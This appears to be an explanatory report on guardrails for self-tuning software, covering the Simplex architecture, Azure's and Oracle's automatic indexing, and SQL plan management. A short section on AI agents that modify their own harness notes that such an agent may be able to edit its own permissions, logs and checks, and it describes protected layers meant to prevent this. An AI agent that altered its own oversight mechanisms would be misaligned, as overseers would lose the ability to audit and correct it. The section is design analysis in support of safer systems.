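# Guardrails in self-tuning production software and what they offer AI agents that modify their own tools

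## What is self-tuning software, and what does a guardrail limit?

Self-tuning software measures its own behaviour as it runs and changes its settings, structures or code in response. A database may add an index, which lets it find rows without reading the whole table, when its logs show that some queries run slowly. Compilers recompile the busiest parts of a running program, and cluster managers, which divide a data centre's work among its machines, raise and lower the memory limits of jobs. Many of these tuners follow rules written by engineers, while others use machine learning. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) lists learned indexes, memory allocators and cache policies among the components that have been deployed in real systems.

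The same paper explains why engineers hesitate to use the learned ones. People who run such systems care more about the slowest request in a hundred or a thousand than about the average, and a learned component usually performs well on average but has no limit on how badly it can perform. Engineers therefore use a guardrail, a mechanism outside the tuning logic that limits which changes the tuner can make, how far they spread or how long they last. A guardrail reduces the harm from a bad choice without improving the tuner's choices.

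### The tuning loop

Self-tuning systems adjust very different things, but they share a loop: measure, propose a change, try it, compare the result with what came before, then keep or reverse the change.

In an invented example, a database server keeps recently used data in a memory cache because reading from disk is slow. The cache's size is a configuration setting, usually called a knob. The server has 16 GB of memory. The cache uses 4 GB, other programs use 9 GB, and 3 GB is free. Over a day, the tuner finds that the cache answers 90 of every 100 reads, in 0.1 milliseconds each. The other 10 go to disk and take 5 milliseconds each, so the average read takes 0.59 milliseconds. The tuner also keeps a list of data the cache recently discarded, and calculates from it that with 2 GB more, the cache would have answered 4 of those 10 disk reads.

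The tuner therefore proposes 6 GB, which should bring the average down to 0.39 milliseconds. One of twenty identical servers gets the new size for an hour at midday. Its reads average 0.41 milliseconds, while those of the other nineteen stay at 0.59. The operators' rule is to keep any change that improves read time by more than 5 per cent, and this one improves it by about 30 per cent, so the tuner moves all twenty servers to 6 GB.

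At two in the morning, a nightly report starts on every server and needs 2.5 GB of memory. The new setting leaves only 1 GB free, down from 3 GB under the old one, so the servers start moving the contents of memory to disk. The average read time rises to 3 milliseconds, and a monitor sets every cache back to 4 GB. The slowdown is a regression, a change for the worse in something that worked before. Resetting the caches is a rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. The midday comparison could not have caught the problem because the report does not run at midday.

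IBM gave the loop its best-known form. In March 2001 its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described databases with hundreds of tunable parameters that few people knew how to set. In their design, an "autonomic manager" monitors a piece of hardware or software, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at all four steps. This design is still in use under the abbreviation MAPE-K. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a paper on robots that update their learned skills, credits it as the source of the loop.

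The main example in the 2003 article depends on comparing old with new, although this comparison is not one of the four steps. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, regression testers find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then works out which module caused the fault and sends a report to a developer. Kephart and Chess also suggested running new components beside trusted ones that do a similar job, and removing the old components only once their replacements had proved themselves. The article sets out a research programme and reports no measurements. One of its warnings still applies: self-management reduces human error in general but greatly magnifies any error people make in specifying goals, as in the cache example, where the operators got the faster midday reads they asked for.

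### Where guardrails act

Each guardrail acts at a particular point in the loop, apart from two that cover the whole of it.

| Point in the loop | Guardrail | Applied to the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Limits on what the tuner may propose | It may change only the cache size, and only between 2 and 8 GB |
| Try | Hidden trial: a test on real data or traffic while users do not yet depend on the result | A spare server with a 6 GB cache receives copies of live requests and throws its answers away |
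| Try | Limits on rate and reach, above all staged release: a few machines or users first, more while measurements stay good | No step above 2 GB a day; one server first (the "canary"), then five, then twenty |
| Compare | Acceptance gate: a check, outside the system that proposed the change, that decides whether to keep it | Keep 6 GB only if the average read time falls by more than 5 per cent |
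| Keep or reverse | Rollback | Return to 4 GB once the average read passes 1 millisecond |
| Keep or reverse | Fallback: a simpler, trusted component takes over | A fixed rule, a quarter of memory, sets the size in place of the tuner |
| Whole loop | Audit log | A record of every change, with its time and the measurements behind it |
| Whole loop | Off switch | An operator freezes the size and stops the tuner |

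A limit on proposals protects only against dangers that someone has foreseen. A rule that 3 GB must stay free would have blocked the 6 GB cache, but an operator who knew to write that rule would already have known about the nightly report. Rollback needs less foresight because a monitor can react to slow reads whatever their cause, but users have to put up with slow reads until it does. Staged release would have reduced the damage even if nobody had known about the report. If only five servers had been set to 6 GB on the first night, the other fifteen would have run as before.

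Production systems combine several guardrails. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that gradually alters the input data that live prediction models receive. Every change first goes through a controlled trial, which also determines how fast the change may proceed. In production, the system changes only inputs that someone has designated, within preset limits on scope, rate and duration. It monitors prediction quality and business measures throughout, and operators can trigger a rollback by hand.

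A stack of this kind does not provide a proved guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) argues against treating restricted choices, feasibility checks, circuit breakers (which cut off a component that keeps failing) and fallbacks as interchangeable. It distinguishes methods with a proved guarantee for a specific problem from operational mechanisms that monitor cost or run a baseline alongside. The cache monitor is an operational mechanism, because no theorem limits how slow reads can get before it acts.

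Acceptance gates for learned components are also difficult because they rely on statistical estimates. The gate in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* tests a new robot skill on held-out trial runs, and at its chosen threshold it rejects one in five sound candidates. Automated canary analysis makes the same kind of inference from live traffic.

### Harm to speed and harm to correctness

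In the example, every query during the nightly report still returned the right answer, only late, and the harm ended soon after the caches shrank. Suppose the tuner had instead changed the knob that decides whether the database confirms a purchase before or after writing it safely to disk. Confirming first is faster, so the change would pass a gate that checks response times. But if the power then failed, the database would lose the purchases it had confirmed in the last second, and setting the knob back would not recover them.

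If a change makes software slower or more expensive to run, the harm shows up in metrics the tuner already collects and usually stops when the change is undone. Those metrics can stay the same when a change makes the software produce wrong data. Other programs can also read, copy and act on that data, and undoing the change doesn't reverse what they did. Designers of self-tuning databases and compilers therefore try to give the tuner only choices that cannot alter results. For example, an ordinary index changes how a database finds rows but not which rows it finds.

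The distinction is less clear in systems that must respond on time. A flight computer that issues the right command too late has in effect issued a wrong one, and control engineers had to deal with both harms together.

### The Simplex design

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts with a problem it calls the upgrade paradox. Critical systems often run the same software on several computers and act on the output that the majority agree on. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, any bug in the new version affects the whole system.

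Their answer, the Simplex architecture, lets a new controller produce different outputs from the old one as long as it meets the safety specifications. These exclude states that cause damage or injury, and they are kept separate from performance specifications such as response time. The new controller first receives live input while its output is "monitored but not used", and it takes over once that output has settled. If the switch fails, the system can return automatically to the old units. The team demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software. The team reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

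Sha generalized this idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha later illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, where correct order is the critical property and speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers can prove that bubble sort, a slow and simple method, is correct, but cannot prove the same of a complicated fast program. The fast program runs first, behind an interface that lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or alter one. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the list fails the check, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble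 sort sorts the list instead. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

Control commands can't be checked as easily, so Simplex tests the state to which a command would lead. It has to switch to the simple controller early. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides on Sha's article, compares this to braking for a wall, where a driver who waits until the last moment hits it. Designers therefore calculate a smaller, ellipsoidal region inside the set of permitted states. From any point in that region, the simple controller keeps the system inside and brings it to its target. The complex controller operates freely within the region, and the simple controller takes over at the edge. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated,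 its secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Foo sets out another argument from the 2001 article, about where to spend effort. The article models a program's reliability over a fixed running time as e^(−C/E), where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C at 1 and E at 10, a single program works with probability 0.905. If the same effort is divided among three independent versions, each works with probability 0.741, and a majority vote among them works with probability 0.833, which is worse than the single program. If a perfect test instead tries the versions in turn and accepts the first good result, the probability rises to 0.983. All of that gain comes from the test, and Sha granted that independent faults and perfect tests are hard to achieve in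 practice.

Simplex also depends on what Sha calls protection, which means that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them.

Engineers now apply the design to neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) does so for autonomous systems such as robots and vehicles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends it to physical systems that use large general-purpose models for perception and planning, and stresses that the safe controller need not match the functions of the advanced one. For example, a vehicle can pull over without being able to plan a route. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting the design to language-model agents an open question, because their failures come from probabilistic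 reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. Another obstacle is that, for much of what such an agent does, nobody has a simple verified program that could finish the job, as bubble sort can for sorting.

### Agents that change their own harness

An AI agent is a language model that acts on an environment in repeated steps. Its harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, also include the permissions, approvals and logs that limit and record what the agent does. The harness does not include the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training.

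Self-modification here means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness. A new procedure for managing memory qualifies if later runs load it, but condensing a long conversation under a fixed rule does not.

The cache tuner and the cache were separate programs, so a bad cache size could not break the tuner. Kephart and Chess expected that the line between manager and managed element might eventually "melt away", and in a self-modifying agent it largely has. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) calls the result fate-sharing, meaning that a faulty edit can disable the agent together with the logic it would need to diagnose and repair the fault. An edit can also erase the history that would show what went wrong. Permissions and logs are parts of the harness too, so the tuner may be able to change some of the guardrails.

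Bounded self-modification is self-modification under guardrails that the agent cannot edit. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, a candidate harness may revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment that scores it, and the current harness stays in place if no candidate is admitted. Krentsel and colleagues keep the execution history and the decision to activate new code in a protected layer that the agent cannot edit. Both are close to Sha's protection condition.

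They leave correctness open. An edit to a prompt or a tool can change what an agent does as well as how fast it does it, and rolling back the agent's harness won't unsend its messages or restore the files it deleted. Databases, compilers and cluster managers mostly avoid these problems by limiting what the tuner can change. The question is which of their guardrails still work when a language-model agent tunes its own tools.

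## How do cloud databases create and drop their own indexes?

An index stores the values of one or more columns in sorted order, each with a pointer to its row, so the database can find rows without reading the whole table. The database has to keep every index up to date as the table changes. When a program inserts a row into a table with eight indexes, for example, the database also has to write eight index entries.

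Many databases do this work for indexes they don't need. Microsoft's automatic tuning service made twice as many recommendations to drop a duplicate index as to create a new one, according to the company's internal statistics. In a blog post, Microsoft attributes this to different people working on the same database without time to find out what others had done.

An index can also slow down the queries it is meant to speed up. A component called the query optimizer chooses a query plan, the sequence of steps for answering a query, by estimating how much work each possible plan would take. A new index makes new plans possible, and the optimizer may underestimate the work one of them takes and choose it over a faster plan.

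Tuning programs depend on the same estimates. To judge an index that does not exist yet, a tuner makes a "what-if" call to the optimizer, which estimates the query's cost as though the index were there. These estimates take little computation but are often wrong. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared them with measured processor time for a small random sample of plan pairs from benchmarks and customers' databases. In roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs where the optimizer gave the second plan a lower estimated cost, that plan used more processor time than the first. Some plans with an estimated cost two to ten times lower used at least twice the processor time.

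### Azure SQL Database

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes an automatic indexing feature that had been generally available for more than two years. The feature generated index recommendations for every database in the service and carried them out automatically for a large fraction of those databases.

According to Microsoft's current documentation, the service does not recommend an index that would push a database above 90 per cent of its maximum size, or any index for a table larger than 10 GB. It starts a change only when the database is making little use of its processor, data files and transaction log. Once a build has begun, the service does not pause or cancel it, even if the load rises unexpectedly. If the build fails, the service tries again in a later quiet period.

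The service starts using the new index as soon as it exists, then checks whether performance has improved. This validation takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, longer for queries that run rarely. If the service detects a regression at any point, it removes the index immediately. It also removes an index that brings no significant improvement.

At this stage, Azure therefore tests the index on users' own queries rather than in a hidden trial, and users put up with a bad index until the service removes it. The documentation describes no check after the 72 hours. An index might pass and then slow down a quarterly report that first runs weeks later, much as the midday comparison in the cache example missed the nightly report.

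The service can also drop indexes that duplicate others or that no query has used for 90 days. It never drops a unique index, because that index also prevents duplicate values, such as two accounts with the same e-mail address. If the index were dropped, the database could accept duplicates, and restoring the index later would not remove them. The service may also stop dropping indexes when it finds queries that name a specific index, since SQL Server rejects such a query if the index is gone.

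Customers have to turn on most automatic index management themselves. By default, Azure SQL Database doesn't create or drop indexes automatically. Its only tuning feature that is on by default returns a query to its last good plan and doesn't change indexes. In Microsoft Fabric, a data analytics platform, automatic index creation is on by default.

The guardrails also depend on how someone applies a recommendation. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explains that an administrator who approves it in the Azure portal gets the same validation and automatic reversal as in the fully automatic mode. A cautious administrator may prefer to copy the script and run it by hand in T-SQL, the database's command language, but the service then neither validates the index nor removes it.

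In *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?*, database consultant Brent Ozar (2019) describes testing the service on a copy of Stack Overflow's database with only its basic indexes. Twenty simultaneous queries kept the processor and disks at 100 per cent overnight. The service proposed three indexes, all of which Ozar considered good choices. The portal listed one as "executing" for hours, but the index appeared only about half an hour after Ozar stopped the load. Indexes may therefore take longest to appear on databases that are constantly overloaded, even when they would relieve the load.

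About six hours after the load resumed, the service had validated two of the three indexes. One of them had made two queries faster and one slower, though the report did not identify the slower query. So a single slower query does not always lead to an index's removal. This fits the documentation, which describes a gain for the workload, meaning all of a database's queries.

Ozar had also installed a trigger to log every index change. It missed the changes the service made, although a separate system view recorded them. Some readers commented on the article that their release software, which makes the production database match a stored definition, deleted the tuner's indexes at the next release. Another reader pointed out that an index can hide a bug. If a query joins two tables on only one column of a two-column key, it returns too many rows, and it may be slow enough for an administrator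 to investigate. With an index the query runs fast, so nobody investigates the wrong result.

### Oracle's trials on the production database

Oracle's automatic indexing tests an index before any user's query can use it. *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu et al., 2025) explains why these tests run on the production database. The traditional method, testing on a copy, is safe for users, but the copy needs the same data and indexes as the original. For a large database, the storage and the computing needed to keep the copy in sync can each be very expensive. Capturing the real workload and replaying it on the copy is also difficult. Engineers usually replay only a core set of queries, and if they leave out the inserts and updates, the test doesn't measure the work of maintaining the index.

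The same paper describes Azure's service as using a copy of the database. Microsoft's documentation instead says the service validates changes on the database itself, and Ozar saw it build an index there. Das and colleagues also mention large-scale experiments with production databases, which may explain the difference.

Oracle's process starts with a background task that runs about every 15 minutes, with capped processor and disk use. The task generates candidate indexes from the columns that queries search on. It ignores tables small enough to read in one go, and tables whose rows change so often that maintaining an index would take too much work. Each candidate begins as "unusable" and "invisible", which means it exists only as a description. It takes up no space, the database does not have to update it, and users' queries cannot use it.

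The task then takes the most demanding past statements that it has not yet examined and has the optimizer plan them as if the candidate indexes existed. Its store of past statements goes back 373 days, long enough to include jobs such as a year-end report. Oracle can therefore test a statement that last ran eleven months ago, whereas Azure's 72-hour window covers only what users run during that time.

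If the optimizer picks a candidate index, the task builds it, keeps it invisible, and runs the statement with it. The run has a time limit based on the statement's past average, and the task counts exceeding it as a regression. Building the index also replaces rough statistics about it with exact ones. In one environment with 62,723 statements, the optimizer changed its plan for 8,219 once it had the exact figures.

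Each statement then has one of three outcomes:

- If it improves by more than a set threshold, the task makes the index visible and users' queries can use it.
- If it gets worse by more than the threshold, the task records the statement's earlier, faster plan as a "baseline", and the optimizer may not replace that plan with one that uses the new index.
- If the change is smaller than that, the task does nothing and the index stays invisible.

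Making an index visible can cause problems because the database may have to rework many stored query plans at once. Oracle spreads out this work by giving each affected plan a random delay. While one session prepares the new plan, the others continue with the old one. The database keeps monitoring statements after the index is in use and drops automatic indexes that stay unused for a long time.

The weak point of this design is how it accounts for the time that an index adds to writes. The task can rerun a query in the background, but rerunning an insert or update would interfere with users' work, so it estimates the added time from the index's build time per row and the number of rows that change each day. An index becomes visible only if its estimated daily saving is greater than this added time. Before Oracle added the calculation, the processor time of one write statement rose from about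 76 to 155 seconds. Chakkappen and colleagues object to using copies partly because copies tend to miss the time added to writes, but their own method only estimates that time, while a copy with fully replayed writes could measure it.

An invisible index can also slow writes, because the database has to update it once it is built. In one workload, the engineers found 24 indexes that the task had built but never made visible. They would have stayed for a day before the task disabled them, and they appeared to slow the system in the meantime. An index can save at most all the work of running a query, so the task no longer builds one if maintaining it would take more work each day than running the query does.

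Chakkappen and colleagues tested automatic indexing by running workloads with their existing indexes, then running them again after applying the feature's recommendations. The most realistic test used NetSuite, Oracle's business management software, whose developers had already created about 3,600 indexes by hand. The task added 259 indexes and made 59 of them visible, and performance improved by 15 per cent. It also found that the workload did not use 81 per cent of the manual indexes, which took up 60 per cent of the index space. Those indexes could still be useful elsewhere, because the developers had built them for many customers with different data, and a test workload may not contain every query that a customer runs in a year.

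In another test, on a small benchmark called Swingbench, the engineers deleted twelve manual indexes. Automatic indexing replaced them with four, and the database then processed more transactions per second than with the manual set. Its lead grew with the share of writes, because fewer indexes need less upkeep. Before the new indexes were available, running the indexing task slowed the database from 45.7 to 44.2 transactions per second. Throughput rose to 689 once queries could use the new indexes. This fifteenfold gain is large partly because the database started without its useful indexes.

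The task also had to avoid building indexes that were not worth having. For a data warehouse with heavy loading of new data, it generated 180 candidates and built none, because their estimated upkeep exceeded the greatest possible benefit.

Oracle ran all of these tests itself. It says customers use the feature in production but does not disclose their results, and the paper gives no figure for how often an automatic index later turns out to be harmful.

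### When an index helps some queries and harms others

Suppose a new index speeds up forty queries and slows one badly. If Azure's validation counts this as a regression, the service removes the index and all forty lose their gain. Oracle keeps the index and stops only the slowed query from using it. In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Microsoft researchers Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) call full reversal a naive mechanism and suggest an approach close to Oracle's, in which the tuner stops the optimizer from using the index for the slowed query.

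Removing an index has the advantage of ending every kind of harm it causes, including the extra work it adds to writes. Oracle's remedy works only for statements that have a choice of plan. An insert has to update every index on the table, and a baseline cannot prevent that, so for writes Oracle depends on having estimated the extra work correctly beforehand. Oracle's method is also more complex, since the database must monitor individual statements and store an exception for each one that an index harms. If these exceptions mean that no statement may use an index, the index counts as unused and the task eventually drops it.

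### How often new indexes cause regressions

The best-known figure for errors in production comes from Das and colleagues' 2019 paper. As Wu and colleagues cite it, Azure had to revert around 11 per cent of the indexes its service created, because they made queries slower. The figure includes only the harmful indexes that validation caught, not those it missed, and doesn't measure how much users lost before each reversal.

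Wu and colleagues studied index-tuning errors without a validation step to correct them. They used Microsoft SQL Server 2022 and its standard tuning program on 724 queries from four benchmarks and ten real customer workloads. For each index change, they compared the query's plans before and after, and counted a regression when the new plan took at least 50 per cent longer. They collected about 1.2 million pairs of plans from three ways of tuning.

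| Way of tuning | Plan pairs | Regressions | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: add all recommended indexes for a query at once | 724 | 46 (6.4%) | 5.44 hours | 2.88 hours |
| Incremental: add one index at a time until the tuner has no more to recommend | 988 | 101 (10.2%) | 11.12 hours | 15.10 hours |
| Evolutionary: switch between different subsets of the recommended indexes | 1,168,259 | 86,966 (7.4%) | 7,277 hours | 4,559 hours |

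One-shot tuning cut the total running time by 47 per cent, even though one query in sixteen became much slower. Incremental tuning had an only slightly higher regression rate, but it increased total time by 36 per cent. The increase came from one customer workload, Real-DY, which went from 8.7 to 13.3 hours, while the other thirteen workloads together fell from about 2.4 to 1.8 hours. In Real-DY, eight queries with the same type of regression took a combined 8 minutes before the change and more than 3 hours after it.

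The result matters for Azure because cloud services tune incrementally to limit disruption to users at any one time. Small steps make it easier to tell which index caused a problem, but they did not prevent regressions in this study, where the tuner kept every index regardless of its effect and moved on to the next. A service that validated each step could have stopped after the first bad index.

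The rates also vary widely between databases. In the evolutionary data, 29 per cent of the pairs from one benchmark regressed, compared with less than half a per cent of those from Real-DY. The owner of a particular database can therefore learn little about its risk from an average such as 11 per cent.

### Why the optimizer picks the slower plan

Wu and colleagues break down 28 of the more serious regressions by cause, and 23 of them involve a nested-loop join. A join matches rows from two tables, such as orders with their customers. In a nested-loop join, the database takes each row from one table and looks up its matches in the other. A hash join reads both tables once and matches the rows using a temporary lookup structure.

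A new index can slow a query down if the optimizer underestimates how many rows will match. In an invented example, a hash join takes 2 seconds regardless of how many orders match the search. A nested-loop join does one lookup per matching order, and each lookup takes 0.1 milliseconds with the new index. If the optimizer estimates that 1,000 orders will match, it expects the nested-loop join to take 0.1 seconds and chooses it. If 400,000 orders actually match, the join takes 40 seconds. Without the index, each lookup would have required scanning the table, so the optimizer had no reason to consider the nested-loop join and its poor estimate did no harm.

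In a query from one of the customer workloads, the optimizer made a related error on the side of the join where the database does its lookups. It estimated that a step would produce about 53,000 rows, but the step produced 4.4 million. The estimate was equally wrong before and after the new index. In the old plan, the database scanned the table once and used a hash join, and this part of the query took 1.9 seconds. The new plan used a nested-loop join with the index and took 5.4 seconds, although the optimizer had estimated that it would use about 8 per cent fewer resources than the old plan.

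Other regressions occurred because the optimizer stopped grouping rows early. In one benchmark query, the old plan grouped and counted rows before the later joins, which left fewer rows to join. With the new indexes, the optimizer estimated that the joins would produce about 20,000 rows and left the grouping until the end. The joins actually produced 537 million rows, and the running time rose from half a second to 49 seconds.

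New statistics also contribute to the problem. Creating an index gives the optimizer new information about how values are distributed, and the tuning program may recommend further statistics. When Wu and colleagues added the statistics without the indexes, some workloads became much faster and others much slower, so more information did not reliably lead to better plans.

### Predicting a regression before building the index

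Validation in production finds a bad index only after the database has built it, and in Azure's case only after users have felt the effect. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a detector that compares the old plan with the proposed one before the build. It looks for a new nested-loop join that makes up a substantial part of the plan's estimated cost. The old plan has already run, so the database knows how many rows its steps really produced. The detector divides these actual counts by the optimizer's estimates and raises the cost of the new join accordingly:

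corrected cost = cost of first input + f × (cost of second input + cost of the join itself)

Here f is the product of the two inputs' ratios of actual to estimated rows, and a ratio below 1 counts as 1. If the detector finds a matching join in the old plan, it corrects that join in a similar way. It predicts a regression if the new plan's estimated cost is higher than the old plan's after these corrections. In the customer query above, a ratio of about 83 was already visible in the old plan.

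The study compared this rule with three machine-learning detectors, including the one by Ding and colleagues. Each learned detector was trained on thirteen workloads and tested on the fourteenth. In almost every case, two of them detected no regressions at all. Their accuracy was still high because regressions are rare. In the one-shot data, a detector that never predicts a regression is right 94 per cent of the time.

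The learned detector by Ding and colleagues did better, but the simple rule usually beat it. In one-shot tuning on a benchmark with many complex joins, the rule cut running time by 53 per cent, the learned detector by 40 per cent and perfect predictions by 59 per cent. In incremental tuning on one customer workload, the rule cut it by 41.5 per cent, the learned detector by 15.3 per cent and perfect predictions by 41.8 per cent. The learned detector beat the rule on another customer workload, but on several it did worse than accepting every recommendation.

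This comparison favours the rule in one respect, because Wu and colleagues found the nested-loop pattern in the same workloads they used to test the detector, while the learned detectors were tested on a workload they had not been trained on. Ding and colleagues had reported up to five times fewer errors with their method, especially when training and test data were similar, and they designed it to keep learning from each customer's database. But there is some evidence that the pattern holds more widely. When Wu and colleagues created the same indexes in PostgreSQL, a different database system, new and resource-intensive nested-loop joins appeared in about 60 to 100 per cent of the regressions in most tests.

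The rule may still miss a regression if no step in the old plan corresponds to an input of the new join, because it then has no actual row count to use. It may also reject a good index if it can correct the new plan's cost but not the old one's.

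## How does a database try a new query plan without losing the old one?

A query's plan can change even when nobody has edited the query. The optimizer may choose a different plan because data growth has changed its estimates, or because of an upgrade or a new index. Most new plans do no harm, but some are many times slower.

Administrators can avoid these surprises by freezing a plan. Older versions of Oracle allowed this through "stored outlines", and Google's Spanner database lets users pin a plan or a version of the optimizer. But freezing also gives up improvements, as Chakkappen, Ziauddin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-time SQL Plan Management in Oracle*. If a new index could cut a query from ten seconds to one, a frozen plan would keep reading the whole table.

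### From manual approval to background checks

Oracle introduced SQL Plan Management in version 11g as a compromise. For each managed statement, the database keeps a history of its plans and normally uses only those marked "accepted". A second label records whether the database has tested the plan's performance, so a plan can have one of four statuses.

| Status | How a plan gets it |
|---|---|
| Accepted, verified | It did better than another plan in a test |
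| Accepted, unverified | A user added it by hand |
| Not accepted, verified | It did no better than another plan in a test |
| Not accepted, unverified | The optimizer has generated it, but nobody has tested it |

When the optimizer generates a plan that isn't accepted, the database stores it and runs an accepted one instead. It keeps each accepted plan as a set of hints that record the plan's main choices, rather than in finished form, and rebuilds the plan by recompiling the statement with those hints. If it can rebuild several accepted plans, it uses the one with the lowest estimated cost. If it can't rebuild any, perhaps because someone has dropped an index they need, it runs the new plan.

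In version 11g, administrators loaded the statements and started the tests themselves. In version 12c, a background task tested the new plan by running it and an accepted plan and comparing the two. Version 19c also searched past measurements for statements that had several plans with very different performance, to protect statements nobody had registered.

These background checks had three main weaknesses. First, the task could not always reproduce the user's session. Oracle can add conditions to a query depending on who runs it, for example so that a manager sees only one region's sales. If the background session lacked those conditions, the database would either fail to rebuild the plan or measure it under the wrong circumstances. Second, the task had little processor time and skipped some statements to save resources. Third, it could run only for a short period, such as 30 minutes, which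 is too short to test a query that takes an hour. Users could keep running a bad plan until the task reached that statement. This mattered more in the cloud, where Oracle installs patches automatically and customers have little control over when plans change.

### One trial run in the user's session

Real-Time SPM, introduced in Oracle 26ai, moves the test into the user's session. When the optimizer generates an untested plan, the database looks for an older "reference plan" that it can still rebuild and has stored measurements for. It then runs the new plan once to answer the user's query and compares the processor time and number of data blocks read with the reference plan's averages. It does not use elapsed time, which varied widely in Oracle's tests even when the plan stayed the same.

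This is a live trial, because the user is waiting for the result. Oracle's automatic indexing puts a time limit on its background tests, but Real-Time SPM has no such limit, since cutting off a user's query would be a visible failure. Real-Time SPM is designed to limit a bad plan to one run, but that run can last any length of time.

In a hypothetical example, a query lists the open orders in a sales region. Its accepted plan, A, has averaged 2 seconds of processor time. After an upgrade, the optimizer generates plan B, and the database runs B for the next user.

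- If B takes 1 second, the database accepts it and can use it from then on.
- If B takes 2.1 seconds, the difference is too small to matter. The database discards the compiled copy of B and returns to A.
- If B takes 9 seconds, the database also returns to A, but it marks B for a second check.

The second check is necessary because A's 2-second average may be out of date. The number of open orders may have grown tenfold since the database last ran A, and A might now take 14 seconds. So the next time the optimizer generates B, the database runs A instead and compares the result with B's 9 seconds. Oracle calls this reverse verification. The database accepts B as well if A takes 14 seconds, but not if A takes 2.2 seconds.

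The database also checks for stale measurements before the first trial. It recalculates A's estimated cost and compares it with the estimate stored alongside the old measurements. If the two are far apart, B can't be accepted in its first trial, even if it takes only 1 second, and has to wait for the reverse check.

Accepting both plans can be the right outcome, because plan A may suit a region with few open orders and plan B a region with many. Once both are accepted, the database chooses between them by estimated cost for each region. It still relies on the optimizer's estimates, but only to choose between plans that have each done well in at least one comparison.

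### How often the new plan was worse

Chakkappen and colleagues collected results from 20,015 production and test databases in Oracle's cloud over five days. Oracle installed no patches during that time, so the plan changes came from causes such as new data and new indexes. In 921,820 first trials, the new plan was better in 33 per cent, similar in 46 per cent and worse in 21 per cent. Freezing every plan would have avoided the worse plans but also lost the better ones, which were more common.

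The median slower plan read 3.84 times as many data blocks as its reference plan, and the worst read 6.7 million times as many. Each slower plan had already run once for a user, at least in part, before the database rejected it.

The optimizer later generated the same slower plan again in 36,017 cases, which triggered a reverse check. The check overturned the first verdict in 1,380 of those cases, or about 4 per cent. Chakkappen and colleagues subtract the 1,380 from the 190,588 slower plans and report 189,208 prevented regressions. That total probably overstates the benefit during the five days. The figures show no second attempt to use the slower plan in the other 154,571 cases, so there may have been no further slow run to prevent. Those verdicts also had no reverse check, so some may be wrong.

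Oracle's engineers compared the live method with the background one in a controlled test. They ran 2,117 statements from a customer's data warehouse and imitated an upgrade by switching the optimizer from its version 18.1 behaviour to 23.1. In eight hours, the background task accepted 63 plans, which reduced the processor time for the whole workload from 462 minutes to 455. Real-Time SPM accepted 217 plans in two runs that together took less than four and a half hours. The first run used about 490 minutes of processor time because it included the trials of bad plans, and later runs used about 443. Most of the gain came from the first trials, and the reverse checks added little.

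The engineers then let automatic indexing add 204 indexes to the same workload. Performance improved about fourfold, although some statements read up to 100 times as many data blocks as before. With Real-Time SPM on, the whole workload read 11 per cent fewer blocks and used 3 per cent less processor time than with the indexes alone. Finding and comparing old plans added very little work. In the upgrade test, compilation took 3.91 minutes of processor time, compared with 3.87 under the background method.

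### Returning to the last good plan

Unlike Oracle, which keeps the old plan unless the new one is clearly better, Microsoft's databases use the new plan until measurements show that it is worse. Automatic plan correction then forces the optimizer back to the last good plan. This is the only tuning step that Azure SQL Database takes by default.

The correction relies on Query Store, a record of each query's plans and their performance. According to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning*, the database acts if it estimates that the old plan would save more than 10 seconds of processor time, or if the new plan produces more errors, such as time-outs. It calculates the saving as follows:

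estimated saving = recorded runs of both plans × (average time of new plan − average time of old plan)

In one of Microsoft's sample results, a query slowed from 3 to 46 milliseconds, and the estimated saving was 11.59 seconds, which corresponds to about 270 recorded runs. The rule favours queries that run often. A monthly report that slowed from 1 second to 3 would need more than five recorded runs to pass the threshold.

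After forcing the old plan, the database keeps measuring. If the old plan is no better, the database releases it and compiles a new one. If it is better, the database keeps it until the next recompilation, which can follow a change to the tables or a statistics update. As with Oracle's stored hints, the database may not be able to rebuild the old plan exactly. Microsoft promises a plan that is "the same or similar", and warns that in rare cases the rebuilt plan may perform much worse.

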